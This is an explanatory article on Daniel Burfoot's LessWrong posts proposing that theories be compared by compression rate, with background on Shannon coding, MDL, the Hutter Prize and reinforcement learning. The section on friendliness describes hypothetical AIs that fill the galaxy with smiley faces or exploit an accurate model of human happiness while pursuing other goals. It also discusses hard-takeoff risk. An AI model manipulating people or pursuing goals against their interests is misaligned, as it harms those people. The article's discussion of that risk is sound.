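# Daniel Burfoot's LessWrong posts on compression, science and AI (2010–2011)

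## Background: Burfoot, LessWrong and data compression

In May 2010 Daniel Burfoot published three connected posts on LessWrong, a public forum on rationality and artificial intelligence (AI) that opened in 2009 around the essays of the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Burfoot argued that scientists should compare theories by how much each can compress a large database, and that AI could become an empirical science by doing the same. He called this procedure the Compression Rate Method (CRM). Much of the dispute that followed depended on a few facts about data compression and on how much of the proposal the forum's readers already believed.

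### The author and his texts

*Compression Rate Method for Empirical Science and Application to Computer Vision* (2010), the paper that accompanied the posts, lists Burfoot as an "Independent Researcher", but he had academic training. Years later, a LessWrong user named DanB wrote that he had finished his PhD in 2010 with a thesis on the link between compression and modelling. The account shows no surname, but DanB is almost certainly Burfoot, because he also mentions a book of his with closely related ideas.

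Burfoot seems to have been reading Yudkowsky before LessWrong existed. Around 2008, an account in the name of Dan_Burfoot commented on the essay "Optimization", warning that people who define intelligence as the ability to perform a particular function usually end up with a superficial imitation of that function. The warning is slightly at odds with his 2010 posts, in which he set AI researchers a single measurable task.

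The texts appeared in this order:

- May 2010, before the 20th: *Preface to a Proposal for a New Mode of Inquiry*, the first post.
- 20 May 2010: *Development of Compression Rate Method*, the second post.
- 27 May 2010: *Compression Rate Method for Empirical Science and Application to Computer Vision*, the paper, on the preprint server arXiv.
- 30 May 2010: *Significance of Compression Rate Method*, the third post.
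- April 2011: *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, a book in draft.

None of the posts was popular, but two drew long arguments. Daniel_Burfoot's profile page shows 2 points and 85 comments for the first, 12 points and 21 comments for the second, and 4 points and 60 comments for the third. It lists no top-level post on the subject from 2011. The next posts after the third are "Job Postings?" and then, about three years later, a notice of a visit to the San Francisco Bay Area. Burfoot developed the argument further in the book rather than on LessWrong.

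### What LessWrong readers already accepted

Yudkowsky's essays taught a Bayesian view of evidence. On this view a belief is a matter of degree, which one can write as a probability, and Bayes' rule fixes how new data should change it. For a theory T and data D,

P(T | D) ∝ P(T) × P(D | T).

The first factor on the right, the prior, is the probability of the theory before seeing the data. The other factor is the probability the theory assigned to the observed data. A theory that confidently predicted the data therefore gains over one that spread its probability across many possible outcomes.

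The rule does not specify the prior, so the forum's regulars relied on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two theories that explain the facts equally well. In the quantitative form they had in mind, each theory is written as a computer program, and its prior is halved for every extra bit of program. A theory whose program is ten bits longer therefore starts out 1,024 times less probable.

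In the *Preface*, Burfoot wrote that nobody up to date on information theory, machine learning and Bayesian statistics would be shocked by what he had to say. Some readers found his ideas more familiar than he would have liked. One commenter on the third post described the CRM as an epistemology "which the entire reader base already agrees with", and asked what was new. This was an exaggeration, since at least two readers of the second post wrote that some or all of the idea was new to them, but it accurately described the people who argued with him most.

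### Code length

A lossless compressor re-encodes data in fewer bits, from which a decoder can recover the original exactly. (The JPEG format for photographs, by contrast, permanently discards detail that the eye hardly notices.) As Steinruecken explains in *Lossless Data Compression* (2014), lossless methods work because some inputs are more probable than others. The compressor gives short descriptions to probable inputs, which requires longer descriptions for improbable ones.

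Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, found the ideal exchange rate. If a model gives an outcome x the probability P(x), the best length for its code is

L(x) = −log₂ P(x) bits.

An outcome predicted at 1/2 costs 1 bit. One predicted at 1/4 costs 2 bits, and one predicted at 1/1024 costs 10.

The logarithm comes from a limit on codeword lengths. If a decoder reading a stream of bits is to know where each codeword ends, no codeword can be the beginning of another. If 0 is a codeword, for example, every other codeword has to start with 1, so 0 uses up half of the possibilities. A two-bit codeword uses up a quarter, and a codeword of L bits uses up 2 to the power −L. These shares can't add up to more than 1, and neither can the probabilities of different outcomes. A programmer who chooses a set of code lengths is therefore also choosing a set of probabilities, knowingly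 or not. Ideal lengths can be fractions of a bit, such as 0.15 bits, because arithmetic coding encodes a whole sequence as one number and brings the total to within about two bits of the ideal sum.

In a hypothetical record of 1,000 days, 900 were dry and 100 were wet. Four forecasters each announce one fixed probability of a dry day, and each forecast is the basis of a compressor for the record.

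| Forecast for every day | Cost of a dry day | Cost of a wet day | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% dry | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1,000 bits |
| 90% dry | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits | 469 bits |
| 99% dry | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits | 677 bits |
| 10% dry | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits | 3,005 bits |

Better predictions give shorter files, and the forecast that matches the true frequency gives the shortest. A forecaster who puts the chance of a dry day at 99% does better than one who claims to know nothing, but needs many bits to record each of the hundred wet days. A forecaster who mixes up the chances of wet and dry days triples the size of the file. Getting below 469 bits would require learning more about the weather, for instance that wet days tend to follow wet days, and building that into the forecast.

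### Why no compressor can shorten every file

No lossless compressor can shorten every string of a given length. It has to turn different inputs into different outputs, or the decoder could not tell which original to restore. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings: four of two bits, two of one bit, and the empty string. So at least one of the eight cannot be shortened. The same argument holds for any length M, because there are 2^M strings of M bits and only 2^M − 1 shorter ones.

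In his third post, Burfoot relies on a stronger claim, that no compressor can average fewer than M bits over all M-bit strings. Counting alone does not establish this. If a compressor maps the eight 3-bit strings to the seven shorter strings (including the empty string) and one 3-bit string, the outputs total 13 bits, an average of 1.625. But the decoder must then learn separately where each output ends, and that information also takes up space.

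The claim is true for codes that mark their own end. The eight shares of the budget add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/8. Because the share 2^−L is a convex function of the length L, the average length must then be at least 3 bits. The same reasoning gives M bits in general. The missing condition does not harm Burfoot's argument, because even a code that leaves its ends unmarked saves fewer than two bits on average, however large M is, which is negligible for a database of billions of bits.

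For example, a code for three-bit strings could give 000 the codeword 0 and write each of the other seven strings as a 1 followed by its own three bits. One string shrinks by two bits and seven grow by one, so the average length across the eight strings rises from 3 bits to 3.625. The code saves space only on data in which 000 turns up more than a third of the time, so anyone who uses it to save space assumes that the data are like that. Burfoot calls the general result the No Free Lunch theorem of data compression, and the third post uses it in a philosophical argument.

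### Kolmogorov complexity, MDL and MML

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, which measures how short the string could possibly become. A million zeros have a very low complexity, since a one-line program prints them. So do the first million digits of π, although they look random. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because most strings have no regularity to exploit. By the same counting as before, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

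Two features of Kolmogorov complexity matter for Burfoot's proposal. First, no program can compute it for every string. A working compressor gives only an upper limit, so a shorter description may still exist. Second, its value depends on the programming language, but for any two languages the difference is at most a fixed constant, roughly the length of a translator from one to the other. Burfoot writes that for a large and complex string the complexity is "an absolute quantity", independent of the observer's prior beliefs. This is nearly right, because the constant is small relative to a vast database. But two theories whose scores differ by less than the constant could still swap ranks if the judges changed languages.

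In his account of his thesis, DanB adds a practical test for whether a compressor could compress the data further. If its model of the data were perfect, the encoded bits would look like coin tosses. Half of them would be 1s, and so would half of the bits that follow the pattern 010. Any departure from this shows a regularity that the model doesn't capture.

Statisticians had turned these ideas into usable methods long before 2010. Chris Wallace and David Boulton proposed minimum message length (MML) in 1968, and Jorma Rissanen proposed minimum description length (MDL) in 1978. Both choose the theory that minimizes the combined length of the theory and the data encoded with it. MML is explicitly Bayesian and derives the length of a theory from a prior, while Rissanen wanted to do without priors. The commenters on LessWrong mostly did not discuss this difference.

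The connection with Bayes' rule takes one line. Take logarithms of both sides and change the signs:

−log₂ P(T | D) = −log₂ P(T) − log₂ P(D | T) + a constant.

The first term on the right is the code length of the theory, and the second is the code length of the data given the theory. The most probable theory is the one with the smallest sum. Anyone who accepted Bayes' rule and a prior that favours short theories was therefore committed to something very close to Burfoot's criterion before he wrote his posts.

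The sum also guards against overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of one data set so closely that predictions on new data get worse. Suppose stating the 90% rate for the weather record takes ten bits, which brings the total to 479 bits. A rival theory with a separate rate for each month needs 120 bits to state its twelve rates, so it has to save more than 110 bits on the data to reach a lower total. It may do so if the months really differ. Otherwise, the twelve rates will typically save only about eight bits by fitting chance variation, and the simpler theory will have a much lower total.

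This was current research when Burfoot was writing. *Statistical methods improved by data compression techniques*, a 2010 news item from CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, described a new thesis in the area and reported a mathematical proof, based on the link with compression, that the simplest explanation is "often" best. The word "often" matters because such a proof depends on assumptions about where the data come from.

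### Mahoney's benchmark and Hutter's prize

Compression had also been used as a test of intelligence before Burfoot's posts. In 1951 Shannon published an experiment in which people guessed a passage of English letter by letter. He estimated from their guesses that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter, compared with 4.75 bits if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely. People guess so well because they know how words are spelled, how sentences are built and what usually happens in the world. A program that guessed as well would need much of the same knowledge.

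Gwern's *‘compression’ directory*, an online bibliography, lists Shannon's paper along with one from 1999 by Matt Mahoney, "Text Compression As a Test for Artificial Intelligence". Mahoney, who also wrote the online textbook *Data Compression Explained* (2010), reasons as follows. Imagine a program that assigns accurate probabilities to human conversation. Given a question q, the probability that a person replies with a is

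P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q),

where qa is the question followed by the answer. The program can compute both quantities on the right. If it picks its replies with these probabilities it will answer as people do, and it will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation alone.

This argument is hard to fault for perfect prediction, but it applies less well to partial progress. Many of the bits in a text file encode spelling, formatting and stock phrases, and a program can improve its score for a long time by predicting these better, without understanding anything.

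Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark ranks programs by how small they can make the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia file. It adds the size of the decompression program to the size of the compressed data, so that nobody can win by storing the text in the program. Marcus Hutter, who works on mathematical theories of general intelligence, funded the same kind of test. The Hutter Prize has rewarded improvements in compressing Wikipedia text since 2006. In 2010 its file held 100 million bytes, and the total also included the size of the decompressor.

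One commenter on the second post objected that Hutter and his colleagues had understood the principle for years and had computable algorithms based on it, but still had not produced anything with the intelligence of a three-year-old. The objection has some merit, because somebody still has to think of the programs that a scoring rule ranks.

In his second post, Burfoot credited Yudkowsky's essays, MDL and Kolmogorov complexity, and singled out Mahoney's rationale for the text benchmark. The appendix on related work in his draft book begins with the Hutter Prize. He thought the new ideas lay mostly in the method's implications, particularly its use in computer vision. He told a commenter that nobody in that field was thinking about large-scale lossless compression of natural images.

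## The first post: artificial intelligence as an empirical science

In *Preface to a Proposal for a New Mode of Inquiry*, Burfoot explained what he thought had gone wrong in AI and what kind of remedy it needed, but he left the CRM for the second post. This annoyed some readers. One asked "So... what's your proposal?" and another advised him to cut his next article to about 500 words. Readers still found plenty to dispute, because his diagnosis relied on strong claims about science, intelligence and other people's research.

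### What had gone wrong

Burfoot began with three successes. A chess program had beaten the top human grandmaster, robotic cars had driven 132 miles across the Mojave desert, and Google translated Spanish into English quite well. But computers still found Go difficult, the cars were not ready to share a road with human drivers, and Google's translations from Japanese contained glaring mistakes. Burfoot took these failures as a sign that the successes were isolated solutions to problems that had turned out to be easier than they looked, and not part of any general theory.

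One commenter had a more ordinary explanation, that researchers need to show results and can only get them on narrow problems while their tools are weak. The commenter expected that someone would eventually build an AI by combining many specialised parts, in which case early progress would look like a run of isolated successes.

Burfoot argued that several research programmes of the day were old enough that, if any of them led to an amazing result, somebody would probably have found it already. He called reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, "basically an old idea". He said the same of embodiment, the view that researchers should study intelligence by building robots and putting them in the real world. Computer vision, he wrote, was almost as old as AI itself.

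That argument works only if ideas were all that was missing. Burfoot had reason to doubt this. In a comment posted as Dan_Burfoot around 2008, he had written that full intelligence would require processing vast amounts of unlabelled video and audio, and therefore faster machines. Slow machines could hold back an old method as easily as a new one.

Burfoot thought the obstacle lay in the philosophy of science. In his view, AI researchers had borrowed badly from two established fields, computer science and physics. He called the influence of computer science "a disastrous historical accident" and compared it to letting woodworking shape music because most instruments are wooden. He thought researchers had copied the sophisticated mathematics of physics but not its "obsession with reality".

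The woodworking comparison drew several objections. One commenter quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that computer science is no more about computers than astronomy is about telescopes. Another pointed out that the study of vibrating strings led to theories of tuning and harmony, so instruments did shape music. Burfoot replied that the analogy was only an illustration. His complaint was that computer science combines theory and engineering with very little empirical science.

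A commenter with a doctorate in computer science partly agreed with Burfoot, and reported that courses on hardware, operating systems and compilers had been useless for AI. Later developments weakened this view, because neural networks became practical on a large scale once researchers learned to run them on highly parallel processors, which took much hardware and systems engineering. Another reader of the post had recommended learning to use parallel operations effectively.

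Burfoot also had to defend his remarks about mathematics. One commenter told him that "Math always wins" and that empirical details would never add up to anything better than a brittle copy of Bayesian inference. Burfoot answered that he had nothing against mathematics where it describes reality, as it does in physics, but that in AI and computer vision it often seemed intended to impress. He said that cartographers, zoologists and linguists had done well by going out and recording what they saw. The commenter would have been more impressed by something useful in AI that needed no mathematics. Burfoot could not have offered the CRM as an example, because it scores theories with Shannon's formula.

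### General relativity and the world atlas

Burfoot defined a scientific theory as any "computational tool" that gives reliable predictions, and a scientific method as any process for obtaining good theories. By these definitions, botany and zoology have theories, although botanists and zoologists rely much less on controlled experiments than physicists do. They also make human learning a special case of the scientific method, because people learn to predict their surroundings without controlled experiments. Burfoot promised to show how observational sciences could be as rigorous and quantitative as physics.

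The definition is very broad. A table of tide times counts as a theory because it predicts reliably, even though it doesn't explain why tides occur. Burfoot needed a further standard to rank Newton's theory of gravity above the table, and he meant the CRM to supply it.

Burfoot did not expect theories of AI to resemble those of physics. Physicists deduce a great deal from a few laws, whereas human intelligence, he wrote, has a complex inductive foundation and only "minor deductive operations" on top. A commenter doubted that anyone could make this distinction precise, since any notion of induction can be restated deductively. Burfoot first tried contrasting "2+2=4", which follows from the rules of a formal system, with "Mars is red", which people believe from observation. The commenter replied that a statement about one planet is hardly an induction, because a real induction makes a claim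 about cases nobody has examined, and that a formal procedure for making such claims starts to look like deduction.

In his second, better attempt, Burfoot compared general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, with a world atlas. Both are tools for making predictions. General relativity is deductively complex because using it requires difficult mathematics, but it is "parametrically" simple because it contains only a couple of constants. The atlas requires almost no reasoning to use but many bits to encode.

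By a rough count, the digits of the speed of light, and of the gravitational constant to five figures, fit into fewer than 50 bits. A hypothetical atlas that gives the positions of 10,000 towns to the nearest kilometre needs about 29 bits per town, or 290,000 bits in total. The comparison also avoids the commenter's objection, because it does not require a sharp boundary between induction and deduction. It uses only how much information a theory must contain and how much work it takes to get a prediction out of it, and a theory can require a lot of both. General relativity is less self-sufficient than Burfoot's example suggests, though, because an astronomer predicting where Mercury will be next year also needs measured masses, positions and speeds, which must be stored like the town positions in an atlas.

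Burfoot claimed that intelligence resembles the atlas, and this claim has held up well. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion learned parameters, while a few hundred lines of code are enough to describe how such a model combines them.

### Prediction, planning and reinforcement learning

Burfoot thought that intelligence was nearly all perception and prediction. For example, a person sees a pattern of light, recognises a doorknob, and predicts that turning it will open the door. He thought that planning added little, and that people were terrible at it anyway. They invent a plan, try to predict what would happen, and carry it out if the prediction seems good, so he concluded that "all the 'magic' really comes from the ability to make accurate predictions."

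In reply, one commenter on the *Preface* wrote that "a lot of magic is hidden in the 'invent a plan'", because nobody can evaluate a good idea before finding it. A simple calculation supports the commenter. If a task takes 20 steps, with ten options at each step, there are 10^20 possible plans, and a perfect predictor that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all.

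A defender of Burfoot could answer that prediction also helps with finding plans, since someone who can predict what an expert would do next can try that first. The company DeepMind later tried this idea in Go, which Burfoot had listed among AI's failures. It began its program AlphaGo by training a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players. The network's predictions, which were correct 57% of the time, gave AlphaGo a short list of moves to consider. DeepMind then improved the network by reinforcement learning, as the program played against itself, and trained a second network to predict who would win from a given position. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. A year later DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and learned only from playing itself. It won 100 games to none against the version that had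 beaten Lee.

So prediction can supply plans, but in Go trial and error supplied better ones. The result also counts heavily against Burfoot's dismissal of reinforcement learning. He had named two of its standard algorithms, temporal difference learning and Q-learning, both from the 1980s. The first works by correcting one prediction with a later one. Let V(s) be a program's estimate of the total reward it will collect from situation s onwards. After it moves to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it changes the estimate as follows:

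V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here α sets the size of the correction and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a program playing a board game estimates its chance of winning at 50%, then at 80% after the next move. With α at 0.1, γ at 1 and no reward until the end of the game, it raises its estimate for the earlier position from 50% to 53%. Over many games, the final results come to affect the estimates for opening positions too. Q-learning corrects an estimate for each available action in the same way, so the program can choose the action with the highest estimate.

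Reinforcement learning was therefore already largely a method of prediction, and Burfoot contrasted the two too sharply. Reinforcement learning had also produced a striking result in the early 1990s, when Gerald Tesauro of IBM used temporal difference learning to train a backgammon program that played nearly as well as the best humans.

Burfoot was right that reinforcement learning was an old idea, but he drew the wrong conclusion from its age. By 2025 it was central to AI. In January of that year the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model trained first to predict text and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards mainly for correct answers. During the second stage the model's score on a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians rose from about 16% to over 70%. It also began to write much longer chains of reasoning before answering, which fits poorly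 with Burfoot's view that deduction is a minor addition. Two months later Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on reinforcement learning.

His claim about prediction fared better. DeepSeek applied its rewards to a model that had already learned a great deal from predicting text, and could not have got far without that earlier training. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning made such models more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but that the original models solved as many problems or more when allowed hundreds of attempts. After training on prediction, the models they tested could already find most of the solutions, and the rewards taught them to select those solutions. Researchers could train this step, which the commenter on the *Preface* had called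 magic, but they had to train it separately.

When Burfoot announced his essay *The Rediscovery of Interiority in Machine Learning* on LessWrong, after the news of GPT-3, he congratulated himself "a bit" on having predicted that hand-labelled data would not scale and that systems should learn complex models from raw data. His comment from around 2008 that statistical learning on vast unlabelled data was "about to open new doors" supports this. Others held similar views. A reader asked how his idea differed from self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting missing or future parts of its data, and which the AI researcher Yann LeCun was advocating. Burfoot answered that "unsupervised learning" was too vague to be a good goal for a research community. The reader replied that unsupervised learning is a different and broader term, and that predicting the next word of a text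 is a clear case of self-supervised learning.

### Infants and blank slates

One of the most persistent critics of the *Preface* had already argued with Burfoot in an open thread, a forum page for general discussion. This commenter accused him of treating people as blank slates with a very good reasoning engine, who work everything out from what they see and hear after birth. The commenter wrote that the evidence was against this, since children never make certain grammatical errors in any language and babies share expectations that they have not had time to learn. The commenter concluded that evolution must have supplied some of this knowledge, and that a human was closer to a "heavily formatted slate with respectable context-specific algorithm".

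Burfoot had not linked to the earlier discussion because he thought it tangential. He was writing about the learning problem in its "natural setting", regardless of the particular solution people use, and he asked to postpone the debate until he had explained his main points. The commenter replied that after some 1,500 words there was still no sign of anything promising.

Burfoot's distinction is sound, since an engineer can study flight without studying feathers. But Burfoot had also used human learning as evidence that observation without experiments can produce good predictions. That evidence is weaker if evolution accounts for part of this ability. A baby may need little data because it inherits the results of a very long process of natural selection.

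A machine needs an equivalent, as Yudkowsky had explained in his August 2008 essay "Magical Categories". A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" divides these images into those that fit and those that don't, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. No realistic set of labelled examples could pick out one of them. A learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some concepts to others.

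A preference for short programs is an inductive bias, so the argument doesn't refute Burfoot. It leaves open whether such a general bias is enough when data are plentiful. Language models are evidence that it can be, at least for grammar, since they learn grammar without built-in rules of English. But developers train them on trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps a hundred million before adulthood. It seems that the commenter was right about infants and that Burfoot was right that a machine could learn in a different way.

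### The dispute over friendliness and publication

Another commenter asked, "Er, have you given much thought to friendliness?" On LessWrong in 2010, friendliness meant an advanced AI having goals that are good for people. The commenter recalled Anna Salamon's description of the task of the Singularity Institute, the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky had helped found, as to "discover differential equations before anyone else has discovered algebra". Algebra stood for building an AI clever enough to be dangerous, and differential equations for the much harder task of building one that behaves predictably. The commenter suggested that if Burfoot's ideas were correct, he would be teaching the public how to build a dangerous AI.

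A critic called this task absurd, because nobody can discover differential equations without discovering algebra first. Salamon's aim, as later clarified, was to reach differential equations before anyone unconcerned with friendliness reached algebra. Under this version, safety researchers could learn algebra too, but had a reason to keep it to themselves.

Burfoot complained that readers who thought he was wrong treated him as a crackpot, while those who thought he might be right accused him of "helping to bring about the destruction of humanity". He replied to the second group that there was plenty of time, because it would "take a decade just to convince the mainstream scientific establishment" and a long, hard slog would follow. He added that he had only a good question and no answer to it. The commenter answered that Yudkowsky thought nine geniuses in a basement might be enough to set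 off an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly design ever more intelligent AIs, and offered to forgive Burfoot if he broke his promise to publish the rest.

Other readers debated secrecy more generally. One suggested that Burfoot join the Singularity Institute or a similar group, which would share its insights only after a long probation and a lifelong commitment. The reader based this proposal on the great powers' efforts to restrict the spread of military technology during and after the Second World War. An opponent called it "security through obscurity", arguing that secret work might be on the wrong track, that somebody else might stumble on the same discovery, and that open discussion could help the forum bring friendliness to mainstream researchers' attention.

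Much of the argument concerned the odds of a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in which an AI improves itself too fast for people to respond. One commenter recalled that the economist Robin Hanson had put the chance below 1%, though another reported that Hanson doubted having given that figure. Hanson seems to have joined in, since the next reply to one comment begins "Hi Robin!" That comment cited a panel of the main professional association for AI researchers, which was sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of a large-scale loss of control. The commenter also accused an opponent of excluding everyone's opinion except that of amateurs.

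One reader thought even a 0.1% chance was too high to allow public discussion of how to build an AI. But the risk from publishing also depends on how much the text helps someone build one, and Burfoot's posts could not have helped much. He proposed a way to score programs but did not provide the programs, and Hutter had been offering prize money for a similar test since 2006.

His guess of a decade was good. GPT-3 appeared almost exactly ten years after the *Preface*, and by then many mainstream researchers had accepted the value of large-scale prediction, though not because of Burfoot. But a long delay only partly answered the worry, because Salamon's comparison was about which discovery comes first, and ten extra years help only if people use them to work on friendliness.

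### Could an AI learn what is good?

Burfoot had already thought about friendliness. In an older comment, collected in *All of Dan_Burfoot's Comments + Replies*, he asked how a thinker could write principles that allow for their own revision, and called this very similar to the problem of building a Friendly AI. Around 2008, he had also suggested that people might build intelligent systems while understanding only the broad principles of thought, much as economists understand markets without knowing every detail. This possibility is close to what worried Salamon, because such a system is hard to predict.

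His most relevant comments were replies to "Magical Categories", in which Yudkowsky argued against the AI researcher Bill Hibbard's proposal that machines first learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then treat that happiness as their basic reward. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent AI might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. If its training examples contained only smiling people, frowning people, cats and boats, those examples would not determine whether a molecular smiley face counts as a smile. Even an AI that learned exactly which human expressions are smiles could force people's faces into permanent smiles.

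Burfoot thought the risk of learning the wrong concept was exaggerated. Writing as Dan_Burfoot, he argued that good abstractions exist independently of the observer, and that an abstraction is good if it helps to predict the future. Together with a physical law, mass helps to predict how objects move, and happiness helps to predict what people do. He concluded that a superintelligent AI would have to develop the concept of happiness. He thought it could even work out what Plato called the Form of the Good from human culture and history, much as it could learn the concept "dog" from many pictures.

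The first half of this argument has held up fairly well. Language models that learned by predicting human writing can discuss happiness sensibly and would not mistake a molecular smiley face for a happy person. The second half, about learning what is good, is weaker, because a system that predicts people's moral judgements learns what people call good, including their mistakes, and needs some further standard to identify those mistakes.

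Burfoot's argument also doesn't show that the AI would care about human happiness. A commenter named DilGreen replied that nobody could predict whether an AI would think it worth sacrificing other things to increase human happiness, unless its builders had already succeeded in making it friendly. A skilled poker player works out what an opponent hopes for and uses that to win the opponent's money. An AI could likewise use an accurate concept of happiness to predict people while pursuing some other goal.

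Later commenters on Yudkowsky's essay debated whether an AI might correct its own values as it learned. Rob Bensinger thought this could come too late, because an AI might be able to design more intelligent successors before it understood human values. TheAncientGeek replied that the problem arises only if designers lock the AI's goals in place, since otherwise its moral reasoning should improve along with everything else. But better moral reasoning will lead an AI to revise its goals only if it already gives that reasoning some weight in deciding what to do, and by DilGreen's argument its builders would have to design it that way.

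## The second post: choosing between theories by how well they compress data

*Development of Compression Rate Method* contained the proposal that readers of the *Preface* had been waiting for. Burfoot presented it through three stories about Sophie, an assistant professor of physics. He asked readers to set AI aside and judge only whether the method fairly restated ordinary science.

### Why Burfoot wanted a substitute for experiments

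Burfoot described science as a way of choosing between rival theories. Researchers find an experiment for which two theories predict different results, run it, and discard the theory that fails. A controlled experiment makes this easier because its two set-ups differ in only one factor.

Many fields can't work this way. No two patients are alike, so doctors testing a drug can only assign it at random and hope that other differences even out. No political leader would let economists experiment on the national economy. In computer vision, experiments are possible but uninformative, since a program gives the same answer every time it receives the same image. Researchers in such fields often have plenty of recorded data, though, and Burfoot wanted to compare theories using only that data.

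One commenter thought Burfoot's picture of science was too simple, because scientists rarely test a hypothesis in isolation. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, for example, astronomers kept Newton's laws, looked for another planet, and found Neptune. The CRM has the same problem, since a compressor combines a theory with assumptions about instruments and errors.

### The shaman

A student who calls himself a shaman tells Sophie's class that physics is a hoax, and challenges her to a forecasting contest. She sets a spring to launch a ball that, by Newton's laws, should land after 2 seconds. The shaman consults the wind spirits and writes down that the flight will last between 1 and 30 seconds. The ball lands after 2.134 seconds. The shaman declares victory, because his forecast was correct and Sophie's was off by 0.134 seconds.

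Sophie answers in the next class that a single number and a range are not comparable forecasts. Her forecast should be read as the middle of a probability distribution, such as a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. At 2.134 seconds, its density is about 1.20. If the shaman spreads his probability evenly over 29 seconds, his density is 1/29, or about 0.034. Sophie's forecast gave the result 35 times as much probability as his, which saves about 5.1 bits. With a timer that records milliseconds, she needs 9.7 bits to encode the flight time and he needs 14.8.

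One throw might be luck, so Sophie multiplies the probabilities over many throws. Burfoot gives the rule for preferring Newton as

∏ P_newton(t_k) > ∏ P_shaman(t_k),

where t_k is the time of throw k. Taking logarithms and changing the signs turns this into a comparison of file sizes:

∑ L_newton(t_k) < ∑ L_shaman(t_k).

If the flights really vary as Sophie's curve describes, she saves about 4.5 bits per throw on average. But if a ball stayed up for 5 seconds, she would need 67 more bits than the shaman to record it.

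Burfoot saw this risk as a graded version of the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific theory forbid some outcomes. The shaman's forecast meets that requirement because it rules out a flight of 40 seconds, but it is nearly useless. A compression score shows how much better Sophie's forecast is, even though neither is perfect. An older comment by Dan_Burfoot covers the extreme case, in which a forecaster gives an event zero probability, has no reason to assign it a code, and has a problem if it happens. The shaman's compressor could not encode a record that included a 40-second flight.

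Burfoot doesn't explain where the spread of 0.3 came from. Newton's laws predict the 2 seconds, but the spread depends on the spring and the timer. If Sophie had chosen 0.03, she would have lost the throw by 5.8 bits with the same physics. She also chose the spread after seeing the result, which a fair contest would not allow. A commenter liked the shaman story but found the next two vague, for the related reason that Burfoot never explained how to turn a theory into a compressor.

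### The dead experimentalist and the upstart theory

In the second story, a laboratory explosion kills Sophie's collaborator and destroys the apparatus, which only he could have rebuilt. She has the results of many trials but cannot run new ones. So she turns her theory into a compressor, which shrinks the data from 8.7 × 10¹¹ bits to 3.3 × 10⁹, a factor of about 264. A journal accepts her paper after she offers to release the data and her source code.

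One commenter asked why Sophie could not use the theory to predict data from the same set-up and check the predictions against the data. She could have developed the theory on half of the trials and tested it on the rest. But once she publishes the whole database, rivals can study all of it before they write their theories, so no unseen data remains in it to test them on.

Such a rival soon appears. It has tens of thousands of additional parameters fitted to Sophie's data, and it shrinks the file to 2.1 × 10⁹ bits. The editors point out that it beats her theory on her own measure. Sophie then downloads the rival program and finds that it takes up 800 megabytes.

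| Theory | Encoded data | Compressor | Net code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie's | 3.3 billion bits | negligible | 3.3 billion bits |
| Rival | 2.1 billion bits | 6.7 billion bits | 8.8 billion bits |

Sophie concludes that the compressor's size must be added to that of the compressed file, as it already was in Mahoney's benchmark. Otherwise, a program containing the whole database would reproduce the old data perfectly but predict nothing about new data, which is the most extreme form of overfitting. When the program's size counts, storing a chance detail of the data in the program takes about as much space as encoding it in the file, so moving it there doesn't reduce the total.

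The rival theory's extra program stays the same length as the database grows, while the space it saves increases. If it kept saving space at the same rate, the rival would match Sophie's theory on a database about 5.6 times as large.

Burfoot's numbers don't quite support his moral. Even at 64 bits each, tens of thousands of parameters fill at most 6.4 million bits, a thousandth of the rival program. Most of the program must be something else, perhaps the third-party libraries that come up when Sophie asks for the code. If most of that could be removed, the rival total would fall to little more than 2.1 billion bits and the rival theory would win. Net code length therefore depends on how a theory is programmed as well as on the theory itself, so a better programmer can improve the score without changing the science.

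From these stories Burfoot derived the four steps of the CRM:

1. Obtain a vast database about a phenomenon.
2. Develop a theory of the phenomenon and use it to build a compressor.
3. Add the length of the compressor to the length of the encoded database.
4. Prefer the theory with the lower total.

### Which programming language?

The length of a theory, like Kolmogorov complexity, depends on the language used to write it. Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* illustrates this with the novelist Robert Heinlein's joke that the simplest explanation for anything is that a neighbour is a witch and did it. The explanation is short only because English already has the word "witch". A program would have to spell out what witches are and what they can do.

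Burfoot proposed that researchers fix one programming language in advance. He thought this would answer the charge that Bayesians pick convenient priors, since nobody could choose a language to suit a favourite theory. He imagined a self-taught outsider from an Indian village who has a brilliant theory but has written it in a language of his own. The outsider only has to attach a simulator that lets his program run in the standard language. Burfoot called a database "vast" when it is so large that the length of the simulator hardly matters. Sophie would keep her lead of 5.5 billion bits (nearly 690 megabytes) after almost any change of language.

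### Science and Bayes

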